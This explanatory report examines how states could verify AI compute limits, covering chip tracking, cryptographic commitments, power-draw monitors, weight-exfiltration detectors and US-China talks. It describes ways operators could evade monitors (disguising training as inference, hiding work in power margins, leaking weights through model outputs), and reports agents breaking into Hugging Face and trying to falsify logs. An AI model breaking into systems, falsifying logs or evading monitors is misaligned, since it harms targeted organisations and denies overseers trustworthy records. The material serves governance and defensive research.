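Proposals differ over the thing to be counted, and each choice leaves a different gap.

| What the agreement counts | Example | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Data centres above 100 MW, the approximate scale that Epoch AI tracks | Runs spread over smaller sites, and the purpose of the computing |
| Chips | MIRI's draft treaty: every group larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Smaller groups, smuggled chips, and the purpose of the computing |
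| Training runs | MIRI's draft treaty: approval above 10²² operations and a ban above 10²⁴ | Better algorithms, and extra compute during use |
| Large-scale use | Baker and colleagues: thousands of chips for several months | Smaller or shorter projects |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips over tracking sites, because several data centres can operate as one and governments can start counting chips in the supply chain. But an inspector who knows where every chip is still doesn't know what it is being used for. Baker and colleagues would therefore check large-scale use directly, for both training and deployment. This deals with reasoning models better than a training limit does. Their scheme deliberately doesn't check small projects, which limits intrusion but makes it unsuitable for a danger that a few dozen chips could produce.

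MIRI's draft is the most detailed attempt to combine these approaches. Governments would have 120 days to move every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared and monitored facilities. Developers could train freely up to 10²² operations. Larger runs would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal, except for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to their final location, and factories that could not be monitored would have to stop making such chips.

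The ban would begin below the existing frontier, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Existing models could stay in use. The limit is deliberately low because algorithms may improve and nobody can say in advance how much training makes a model dangerous.

The limit on unmonitored clusters supports the ban on large training runs, but only for a time. Sixteen H100s working efficiently with 8-bit numbers need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with a small unmonitored cluster would be slow. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, the same chips could match the result of a 10²⁴ run in eight months after one year, and in under three months after two. To keep the ban effective, the permitted cluster would have to shrink towards the size of an ordinary computer, and the draft's commentary calls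 monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable.

In an emergency, the director-general of the draft treaty's technical body could tighten a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either government could therefore keep a threshold too high by refusing to act. The supercomputer limits, by contrast, changed whenever one government gave in to its own industry.

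### How long would a limit last?

Compute thresholds can most easily support registration of the largest sites and training runs. Registration is meant to inform governments about the leading developers, who keep building larger and more conspicuous sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Such thresholds could also identify which new models must pass safety tests before release. If negotiators were concerned only with the newest models, they could raise the thresholds as the frontier advanced.

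A limit intended to keep a particular ability out of reach would expire much sooner. Suppose that governments fear what a model trained with 10²⁵ operations can do, and that inspectors might overlook 1,000 H100s. Those chips can perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. If training became three times as efficient each year, they could produce a model with the same abilities after about 13 months. If it became six times as efficient each year, they could do so after eight. If inspectors could reliably find any cluster larger than 100 chips, the limit would last about three years at the slower rate and two at the faster one. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would also stay out of reach of 1,000 hidden chips for two to three years.

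These periods assume that a cheat has access to the latest methods and runs the chips for only 90 days. They suggest that compute limits could support a pause of a year or two if monitoring covered fairly small clusters, but that a ban lasting decades would need other measures as well. Compute limits also could not enforce a rule that banned only military AI.

Both Barnett and MIRI's draft would keep a compute limit effective for longer by also restricting research that makes training more efficient. Barnett thinks some restriction of this kind is probably necessary for any halt longer than a few months. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and would rely on interviews, whistle-blowers and intelligence to learn what they were working on. A government could hardly recruit many of the best researchers for a secret project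 without anyone noticing their absence. But inspectors would be searching for ideas, which are as intangible as model weights, and open societies would have to restrict what scientists may study and publish. Barnett adds that restricting human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

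## Could a rival inspect an AI data centre without learning its secrets?

Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre without seeing any model's weights. To confirm what the chips are doing, inspectors would need to check the code, data and weights, or read signals the chips give off, and either can expose secrets. Researchers have proposed ways to use this evidence without handing it to a rival. By November 2026, they had tested some of these methods on small amounts of hardware, while others existed only as designs.

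Daley offers a useful test case in which the United States and China agree that developers must declare any training run above a set amount of compute in advance and let the other state monitor it. Neither country would have to stop training, and each would get warning of what the other is building, which could spare it a costly emergency effort after a surprise. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly controlled technical office would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for managed access to a site if they didn't match.

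### One run from declaration to confirmation

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ operations and an American developer plans a run of 3 × 10²⁵, which would take 10,000 H100 chips about 90 days. The run would use half the chips in a 20,000-chip data centre. Chinese inspectors would have to confirm that the declared run is genuine and that no second model is being trained on the other chips or at another site.

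| Step | What the inspectors must observe | Who reveals it | What else it may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Number and location of AI chips | Chip makers and data-centre operators | How much computing the country could mobilise, and where |
| Declaration | Size, place and dates of the run | The developer, through its government | When to expect the next model |
| Recording | Fingerprints of the code, data and saved weights | The developer | Very little until inspectors ask to check a file |
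| Checking a sample | Some of the files themselves | The developer, inside a jointly trusted facility | Weights and training methods, if the facility leaks |
| Accounting for other work | Power use, network traffic and records of use | The operator, and devices that both states have vetted | The design of models and the pattern of customers' use |
| Searching for hidden sites | Signs of undeclared chips | Staff, satellites and spies | Whatever else those sources know |

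### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, MIRI, 2024) concludes that governments could start physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would visit each data centre, count its chips and install cameras to show that none were removed. The inspectors would not need access to code, but they would see how big the site was and perhaps how the operator had connected the chips.

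Inspectors could also estimate a chip's location without visiting, by timing its replies to servers. A signal travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem further away. Using several servers in different places could narrow down its position.

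Each chip would sign its answers with a secret cryptographic key. If someone extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place, so Scher and Thiergart expect this method to need chips with better protection against tampering.

### Fixing a record now and proving it later

During training, a developer regularly saves snapshots of the weights. It could keep the snapshots private and send inspectors only a "hash" of each one, along with hashes of the code and data. A hash function is a public calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number, often 256 bits long. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. People also can't work out the contents from the hash, provided the contents are hard to guess.

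Sending the hash therefore commits the developer to the file. If inspectors ask for the file months later, they can hash it themselves and see whether it is the original.

A developer can also commit to many records at once and reveal only a few. It hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. For 1,048,576 records, this takes 20 rounds. The developer can then prove that one record belongs to the set by revealing that record and 20 of the other hashes, while the other records stay private. Engineers call this structure a Merkle tree and already use it for public logs of website security certificates.

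A commitment shows that nobody has changed a record since the developer sent the hash, but the record may have been false from the start. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes commitments to the data that enter and leave the building, which are harder for the operator to invent. Devices on the network cables would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the rival state, while the operator stored the data. Inspectors could then choose records at random and check them in a protected facility. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 records would give a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false one.

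The network device is designed so that neither government has to trust a processor built by the other. Glass splitters copy the light in the cables, so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends. This lets the operator confirm that only hashes leave and the inspectors confirm that the hashes are correct. Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 million bits a second, whereas a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion. They expect a small engineering team could develop a demonstration version in a few months.

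### Re-running part of the work

Inspectors can test the developer's account of a training run by repeating parts of the run. They pick a snapshot, continue the training from there with the code and data the developer committed to, and compare the result with the next snapshot. Suppose the run has 10,000 intervals between snapshots and the developer has falsified 1% of them. Re-running 300 intervals chosen at random would give a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified interval. That takes 3% of the original computation, so a facility with 300 similar chips could keep up with a run on 10,000.

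Even if a developer is honest, a re-run may give a slightly different answer. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add them. Cankaya and colleagues report that finished models can now give identical outputs each time if the hardware, the software and the grouping of requests stay the same. A large training run is harder to reproduce because 300 chips would have to divide the work differently from 10,000. If inspectors allow for small differences, a cheat could hide some things in them. Another unsolved problem, listed by Baker and colleagues, is how to recognise code and data designed to pass a partial re-run.

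The re-run needs the real weights, code and data, so it has to take place somewhere neither government can remove them from. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "mutually verified data centre" for this purpose. Both states would check its hardware and software, and it would run computations without exposing the data to either. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". A government would be sending its developers' most valuable files to a building that its main rival had helped to equip.

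Security features built into chips might let the work stay at the developer's site. Some Nvidia chips already offer "confidential computing", which protects data while the chip processes it and lets the chip produce a signed statement of which program it ran. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. But one of the two states would have to trust chips from the other's suppliers. The inspected state would also have the chips in its buildings, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist tampering by a well-resourced government.

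Cryptographers hope to replace the trusted building or chip with a zero-knowledge proof, which confirms a claim about private data without disclosing the data. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an employer who needs to know that a worker is fit to work at heights but has no right to see the worker's medical details. Existing proofs for AI are not fully secure. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites research in which a "hollow" model passed a proof of model use with little computation. Even a perfect proof would cover only the work the operator chose to submit.

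### Ruling out a second run

Inspectors could look for undeclared work by accounting for all the time the chips were available. Over 90 days, the 20,000 chips in the example provide 1.8 million chip-days. The declared run uses 900,000. If the operator can show that another 700,000 went on answering customers' questions, 200,000 remain unexplained. At the declared run's efficiency, that is enough for about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. But if inspectors can't confirm the customer work, 900,000 chip-days are unexplained, enough for a second run as large as the declared one.

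Power use can help show what the chips were doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings covered 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. A program built from some of the recordings could tell training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in those recordings. Training stands out mainly when the chip updates the model's weights, because this changes the pattern of current.

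They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, testing each disguise against a detector that had learned from the other three. The detectors caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. They caught the fourth 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, and an additional test raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by between 28% and 69%, so a cheat would need more chips or more time.

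The probe has an advantage over the sensors inside a chip because the operator's software controls those sensors and could report false readings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes an earlier test of internal sensors on nine types of chip, in which accuracy was 98% overall but only 43% against the most effective disguise.

Kimpson also built a monitor that learned what the declared work looked like on one H200, rather than what training looks like, and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 periods of training that he had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The model had only 168 million weights, and he did not adapt the hidden training to evade the monitor.

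One false alarm every 8.8 hours is a good result for a single chip, but at that rate 20,000 chips would produce about 55,000 a day. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising alarms together, as they would during a large training run. Kimpson also found that the monitor depends heavily on its first recordings. If these leave out some permitted work, inspectors will notice the mistake from the constant alarms. But if the operator manages to run training during the recordings, the monitor may later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore need independent evidence of what the chip was doing while the recordings were made.

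A power meter is much worse at measuring how much computing took place. The energy needed for an operation depends on the voltage, the type of number and even the values of the numbers, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much work this could conceal. Let H and L be the highest and lowest plausible energy for each declared operation, and C the lowest energy for each hidden one. Leaving aside energy for cooling and idle equipment, the limit is

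hidden work = declared work × (H − L) ÷ C

Suppose the declared work fills half of a machine's capacity, H is 1.4 units, L is 1.0 and C is 0.8. The operator could run the declared work at L, claim that it needed H, and use the difference for hidden work equal to a quarter of the machine's capacity.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips that power readings alone might not rule out hidden work equal to as much as 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a number format that the chip processes faster. They also showed that a cheat could hide at least 41%. Under the tightest extra restrictions, which included re-running the declared work under the same conditions, the upper limit fell to 5.9%.

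At full speed, the 20,000 chips in the example could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the A100 percentages applied to them, a cheat could hide at least 6 × 10²⁵ of those operations from a power meter alone, six times the threshold of 10²⁵. With the extra checks, a cheat could hide at most about 9 × 10²⁴ in the 90 days, but the hidden total could pass the threshold about a week later. The IAEA has the same problem with measurement errors at large plutonium plants.

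### What leaves the building

Restricting the connections between groups of chips could make a second run impractical, and inspectors would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a slow link to everything else. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second and sends each token in a 200-byte packet, the group needs to send out about 51 megabytes a second. At that speed, sending one full set of updates for a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take more than five hours, and ordinary training requires a great many such exchanges. They think engineers could impose these limits with minor changes to existing equipment. The limits would work less well against newer training methods that communicate less often.

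A more powerful option is a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), a secure processor beside each AI chip. It could save copies of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work, or control which other chips the chip communicated with. A protective case would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

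Inspectors could also make a hidden run less useful by stopping its results from leaving the data centre. An operator who controls a model's answers can hide a little information in them, since a model usually has several acceptable ways to continue a sentence. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence in which a separate server recomputes the model's answers and looks for choices the model was unlikely to have made. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, this left less than 0.5% of the original capacity for hidden messages. Smuggling out a one-terabyte model would have taken more than 200 days instead of about one day.

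That figure assumes modest traffic. Cankaya and colleagues apply similar leakage to a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity, where the cheat controls every answer, and find that a terabyte could escape in under three days. Removing the small differences between the original computation and the repeat would prevent most of this leakage.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) makes it more practical to monitor a model's answers for leaked weights. Its test can run after every answer indefinitely while keeping the chance of any false alarm below a chosen level. The test was tried on four models, and some very slow leaks went undetected for 250 answers. The method could therefore delay the theft of a whole model, but it would not stop someone from sending out something as short as a password.

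The sensors could also reveal secrets to the inspectors. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that used power or electromagnetic signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks. But inspectors may not need such detailed signals. The probe's accuracy hardly fell when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one measurement in 256, which suggests that the device could discard most of what it records. They did not test how much a spy could still learn from the rest.

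### Asking people, and finding hidden sites

Baker and colleagues consider whistle-blower programmes the most ready to use of their methods because they need no new technology. A large secret run needs many people, any of whom might report it. If 100 people knew about a violation and each independently had a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. A government could reduce that chance by choosing loyal staff and threatening the rest. Interviews have a similar weakness because people may lie convincingly, and an engineer who answers questions about one project may reveal others.

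Intelligence agencies can work without the other state's permission, but they may be unable to show their evidence to third parties without exposing a source. They matter most for finding undeclared sites, because a monitor on a declared chip cannot detect chips elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that facilities remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. If a state does try, they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. This is more pessimistic than MIRI's draft treaty. Even 10,000 would be enough to repeat the run in the example, so the two states could verify every declared chip and still miss the violation.

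### How soon could inspections begin?

The three main reports on verification reach different conclusions partly because they differ in scope and assumptions. Scher and Thiergart emphasise what inspectors could do if governments let them in. Baker and colleagues look for methods that protect secrets, and consider only large projects. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training over many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and the rules cover secret military work.

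| | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible with existing means | Visits, chip counts, cameras, interviews and whistle-blower programmes | Whistle-blower programmes, interviews and national intelligence | Agreements to pool resources, and to share chips or knowledge if the sender accepts the risk of misuse |
| Needs building | Trusted computing facilities, secure processors and a system for tracking chips | Secure chips, network taps, sensors and small trusted clusters | Monitoring hardware in data centres and a mutually verified data centre |
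| Time needed | Less than two years for one secure processor, but years of research for most methods | Depends on significant progress with a list of research problems | Five years of serious effort for rules on data-centre computing |
| Especially difficult | Identifying training from power use when a state is hiding it | Securing chips when a state distrusts the supplier | Detailed rules for AI in mobile weapons |

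The 2026 power tests give some reason to be more hopeful about identifying training than Scher and Thiergart were. But the tests did not take place in a working data centre or against a government that could study the detector and practise evading it.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: chip security, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistle-blowers, interviews and intelligence. They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. If each had an even chance of exposing a violation, six independent layers would expose it 98% of the time. But a secret site built from older or smuggled chips could escape all three technical layers, leaving only the three that depend on people and reducing the chance to 88%.

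Mobile weapons are hard to inspect with any of these methods. A drone carries its chip outside any monitored building, and its owner can load new software after the inspectors leave. An inspector who examined the drone closely might also learn how to defeat it in battle. Harack and colleagues rate verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and expect it to remain limited after five years of effort.

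Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors can compare physical measurements with objective standards, but no comparable measurement shows in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are trying to infer a model's behaviour from its internal workings, but their methods aren't yet conclusive. Power probes do provide a physical measurement, but it shows only that a chip is training something. Inspectors can use that to check whether large training runs have been declared, but not whether a weapon will behave as the rules require.

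Governments may not have five years to prepare. Shapira (2026), in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, interviews Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, which assessed AI risk for the US government. Harris expects a deadly accident to make Washington demand that China stop, but says the technology to confidently confirm that China had stopped doesn't exist today. Scher and Thiergart would reply that more access can often make up for missing technology. So in a sudden crisis, governments would have to choose between exposing many secrets to human inspectors and accepting a great deal of doubt about whether a rival had stopped.

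### When better monitoring means better spying

New technology does not necessarily make that choice easier. Daley argues that the analysis that exposes a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking reports. If a laboratory regularly declares that its runs were within the rules, those declarations might reveal how often it starts experiments. Records of broken chips could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine either with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, then keep everything until it had better software to analyse it.

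A government that fears spying will restrict the data it provides, which leaves the other state less certain of compliance. Opponents of the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder to reach.

In the transparency–security trade-off, better analysis reduces both the access inspectors need and the access a state can safely allow. The room for agreement shrinks only if the access a state can allow falls faster. Daley does not measure either amount. The missile-factory sensors of the 1980s made agreement easier because they kept permitted designs secret. Rivals can already learn a good deal about large data centres from satellites, so some reports would add little.

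Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. Before adopting a monitoring method, the parties would specify everything it might reveal beyond the answer they needed. They would test how much leaked when inspectors asked repeated questions or combined the answers with other data. The agreement would limit how long inspectors could keep information, and the inspected state would get evidence of what the inspectors had collected and passed on. Daley says that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but that nobody knows whether this would work for a whole monitoring system against a hostile state. Filterability also would not restrict what intelligence agencies learned by other means.

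He also wants experts to test possible ways of cheating before negotiations reach a critical point. They would agree on which threats to consider, disclose their funding, have others repeat the tests and state how uncertain the results were. A panel trusted by all sides could handle the most sensitive work and publish its conclusions without explaining how to cheat. Opponents of an agreement would then find it harder to claim that every imagined way of cheating would make it unworkable.

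Monitoring also has to be fast. If inspectors discover a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model, Daley writes, the system provides "information, not a warning". He calls for checks during training, rapid challenges to suspicious activity, and escalating penalties, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access. The rules for chemical weapons inspections would be too slow, since a host can keep inspectors outside a suspected site for up to 108 hours. In that time, 100,000 H100s working at 40% of their top speed could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold in the example.

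## What have governments agreed on AI, and would the United States and China accept binding limits?

As of November 2026, no international agreement limited how powerful an AI model a country could build. Governments had agreed to study AI together and to respect human rights when using it. The United States and China had also agreed to set up a way to warn each other about serious incidents. None of these promises requires inspecting data centres, so they show how far governments will go when verification is not the obstacle.

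### Who has promised what

Governments have made the weakest commitments in the arrangements that include the most countries. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, and excluded military AI from the remit of both. It appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and American diplomats called the panel UN overreach.

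Governments have issued declarations at a series of summits, none of them legally binding. In 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to cooperate on research. China signed the Paris declaration of 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, but it dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI, and all its commitments were voluntary.

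The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has produced the only general treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must assess the risks of AI systems, ensure that the systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people a way to challenge harmful decisions. They must apply these duties to their own agencies but have more freedom in how they deal with private companies. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and members need not apply it to work that protects their national security. China has not signed the treaty. The United States signed it under President Biden, but signing alone doesn't bind a state to the treaty's duties.

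| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they promise | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | All UN members | To assess evidence and discuss policy on civilian AI | None |
| Summit declarations | 28 countries in 2023, more than 80 signatories in 2026 | Voluntary cooperation | None |
| Statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | United States and China | Human control over the decision to use them | None |
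| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | To exchange views and set up a channel for warnings | None |
| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | United States and China, by the American account | Human involvement in major military actions | None announced |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | To protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Reports to a conference of members |

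The treaty is the only binding commitment in the table, and it leaves out most of what the United States and China fear from each other.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Chinese delegates used the talks partly to object to American restrictions on their country's AI sector, according to 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a Bulgarian report based on Chinese state radio. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither leader had to change his country's forces to comply. Little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and the two presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote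 AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI during trade talks in New York in September. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). But the two governments had also held a "first" meeting in Geneva two years earlier, under Biden, and those talks evidently did not create a process that outlasted a change of president.

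Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet again by November to exchange views on risks and benefits, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described the same two agreements but called the subject AI. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, and the White House said both sides had adopted it. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The Chinese account of the summit added that "AI must be kept under human control". The White House did not explain what would count as an incident or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

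On 10 November Bessent said that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Trump and Xi met again nine days later, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Bessent later told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes". He also said they had agreed that SI must not carry out major military actions on its own. These rules differ, because a drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first but might comply with the second.

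Neither government has resolved the ambiguity. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included the understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, which gave only Xi's more general remark that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the two governments have not said how they would monitor compliance. Seven weeks earlier, the American defence secretary had announced a new command to expand the use of AI and drones. That is consistent with the understanding, which leaves both governments a lot of room to develop military AI.

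The exchange promised for November was separate from the presidents' meeting. The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two governments set it for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described it as forthcoming.

### What hotlines and naval rules achieved

War on the Rocks (2026) classifies the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding between rivals. Arms control, by contrast, restricts what states may own or do. Neither September agreement slows American or Chinese development, changes the balance between the two countries, or provides for verification or enforcement.

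Such measures have been useful before. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The superpowers agreed on a direct link the following June. In 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* in the Mediterranean, Washington used the link to explain that aircraft leaving its carriers were going to investigate the attack. Soviet commanders could otherwise have mistaken the flights for an intervention in the Arab–Israeli war. The two governments added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987 and extended the centers' work to cyber incidents in 2013.

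The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further than a hotline because it regulated behaviour. Crews had to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals, and stop aiming guns in mock attacks. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, but in 1988 Soviet ships still deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The agreement worked as well as it did partly because captains could see breaches and neither navy had to give up any ships.

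Hotlines and information-sharing agreements also depend on governments being willing to use them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. That year Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement. Even when a warning gets through, it doesn't compel anyone to act. President Obama used the crisis link in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference, but he had no way to make Putin stop.

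With AI, a government may also not know what its own companies' systems have done. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the target had been a Chinese power company, the US government could have denied responsibility in good faith for that week, even though the attack came from an American laboratory.

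An admission might not settle the matter either. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. Activity logs are the obvious evidence, but VOA reports that the agents tried to falsify the logs at Hugging Face. A government that had ordered an attack could also blame a runaway agent.

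The channel therefore also needs rules about evidence. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks anything affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. Her colleague Kyle Chan would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Even a hotline involves a trade-off between transparency and security, because detailed reports would reassure a rival more than vague ones but would also reveal more about a country's models and weaknesses.

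### Two kinds of race

Whether the two governments would go beyond such measures depends on what each expects to gain or lose. Game theorists show this kind of choice in a table of payoffs. Suppose each government either limits its AI development or races, and the winner gains a lasting advantage worth 10 points. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, worth 5 points on average. If only one races, it wins. Racing subtracts 1 point from a government's payoff. The numbers are invented, and each cell lists the American payoff first.

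| A lasting advantage for the winner | China limits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States limits** | 5, 5 | 0, 9 |
| **United States races** | 9, 0 | 4, 4 |

If China limits its development, the United States gets a payoff of 9 by racing and 5 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 4 by racing and nothing by holding back. It therefore races in either case, and so does China. In this prisoner's dilemma, both end up with 4, although each would get 5 if both held back. Trust alone doesn't solve the problem, because a government certain that its rival would hold back would still do better by racing. A limit would need monitoring and a penalty large enough to remove that advantage, as in Gan's model of a pause.

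Now suppose that a country that races may lose control of its systems, and that each country would lose 20 points in the resulting catastrophe, wherever it began. The chance of catastrophe is 30% if one country races and 40% if both do. Each country's average loss is then 6 points with one racer (30% of 20) and 8 points with two.

| A shared danger of losing control | China limits | China races |
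|---|---|---|
| **United States limits** | 5, 5 | −6, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, −6 | −4, −4 |

If China limits its development, the United States now scores 5 points by doing the same and 3 by racing. If China races, the United States still prefers to race, because by holding back it would lose the contest and still bear most of the danger. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each government expects the other to do. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. Dialogue and inspections can change the outcome by raising that expectation, even without a penalty.

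The prediction also depends on how large the governments think the danger is. A country that races alone gains 4 points over mutual restraint before counting the risk. If racing alone had less than a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected loss would be less than 4 points, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Mutual restraint also requires both governments to see the danger. If only China feared losing control, the United States would race whatever China did, and China would then race too. The governments therefore have good reason to compare evidence about risk before negotiating a cap.

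The tables leave out a great deal. Governments can choose intermediate levels of restraint and change course later, and they may disagree about who is ahead. Each may also believe that its own developers are careful and that the danger comes from the other side, in which case it would see racing as protection.

### Which race do the two governments see?

The 2026 incidents suggest that loss of control over AI is a real danger that can cross borders. After the Hugging Face attack, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. AI errors can also spread without an intrusion. War on the Rocks cites an episode in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran, when false intelligence from an AI system almost led to war between the United States and China. Both governments would want to avoid such a war, even if each still hoped to win the technological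 contest.

None of these episodes caused the sort of loss that the 20 points represent. Governments can respond to a website break-in by setting up a warning channel and still be unwilling to give up a lead. Hotlines and incident rules are worth having in either kind of race, since an accidental war benefits nobody. The September agreement is therefore weak evidence that either government fears a catastrophe enough to stop racing.

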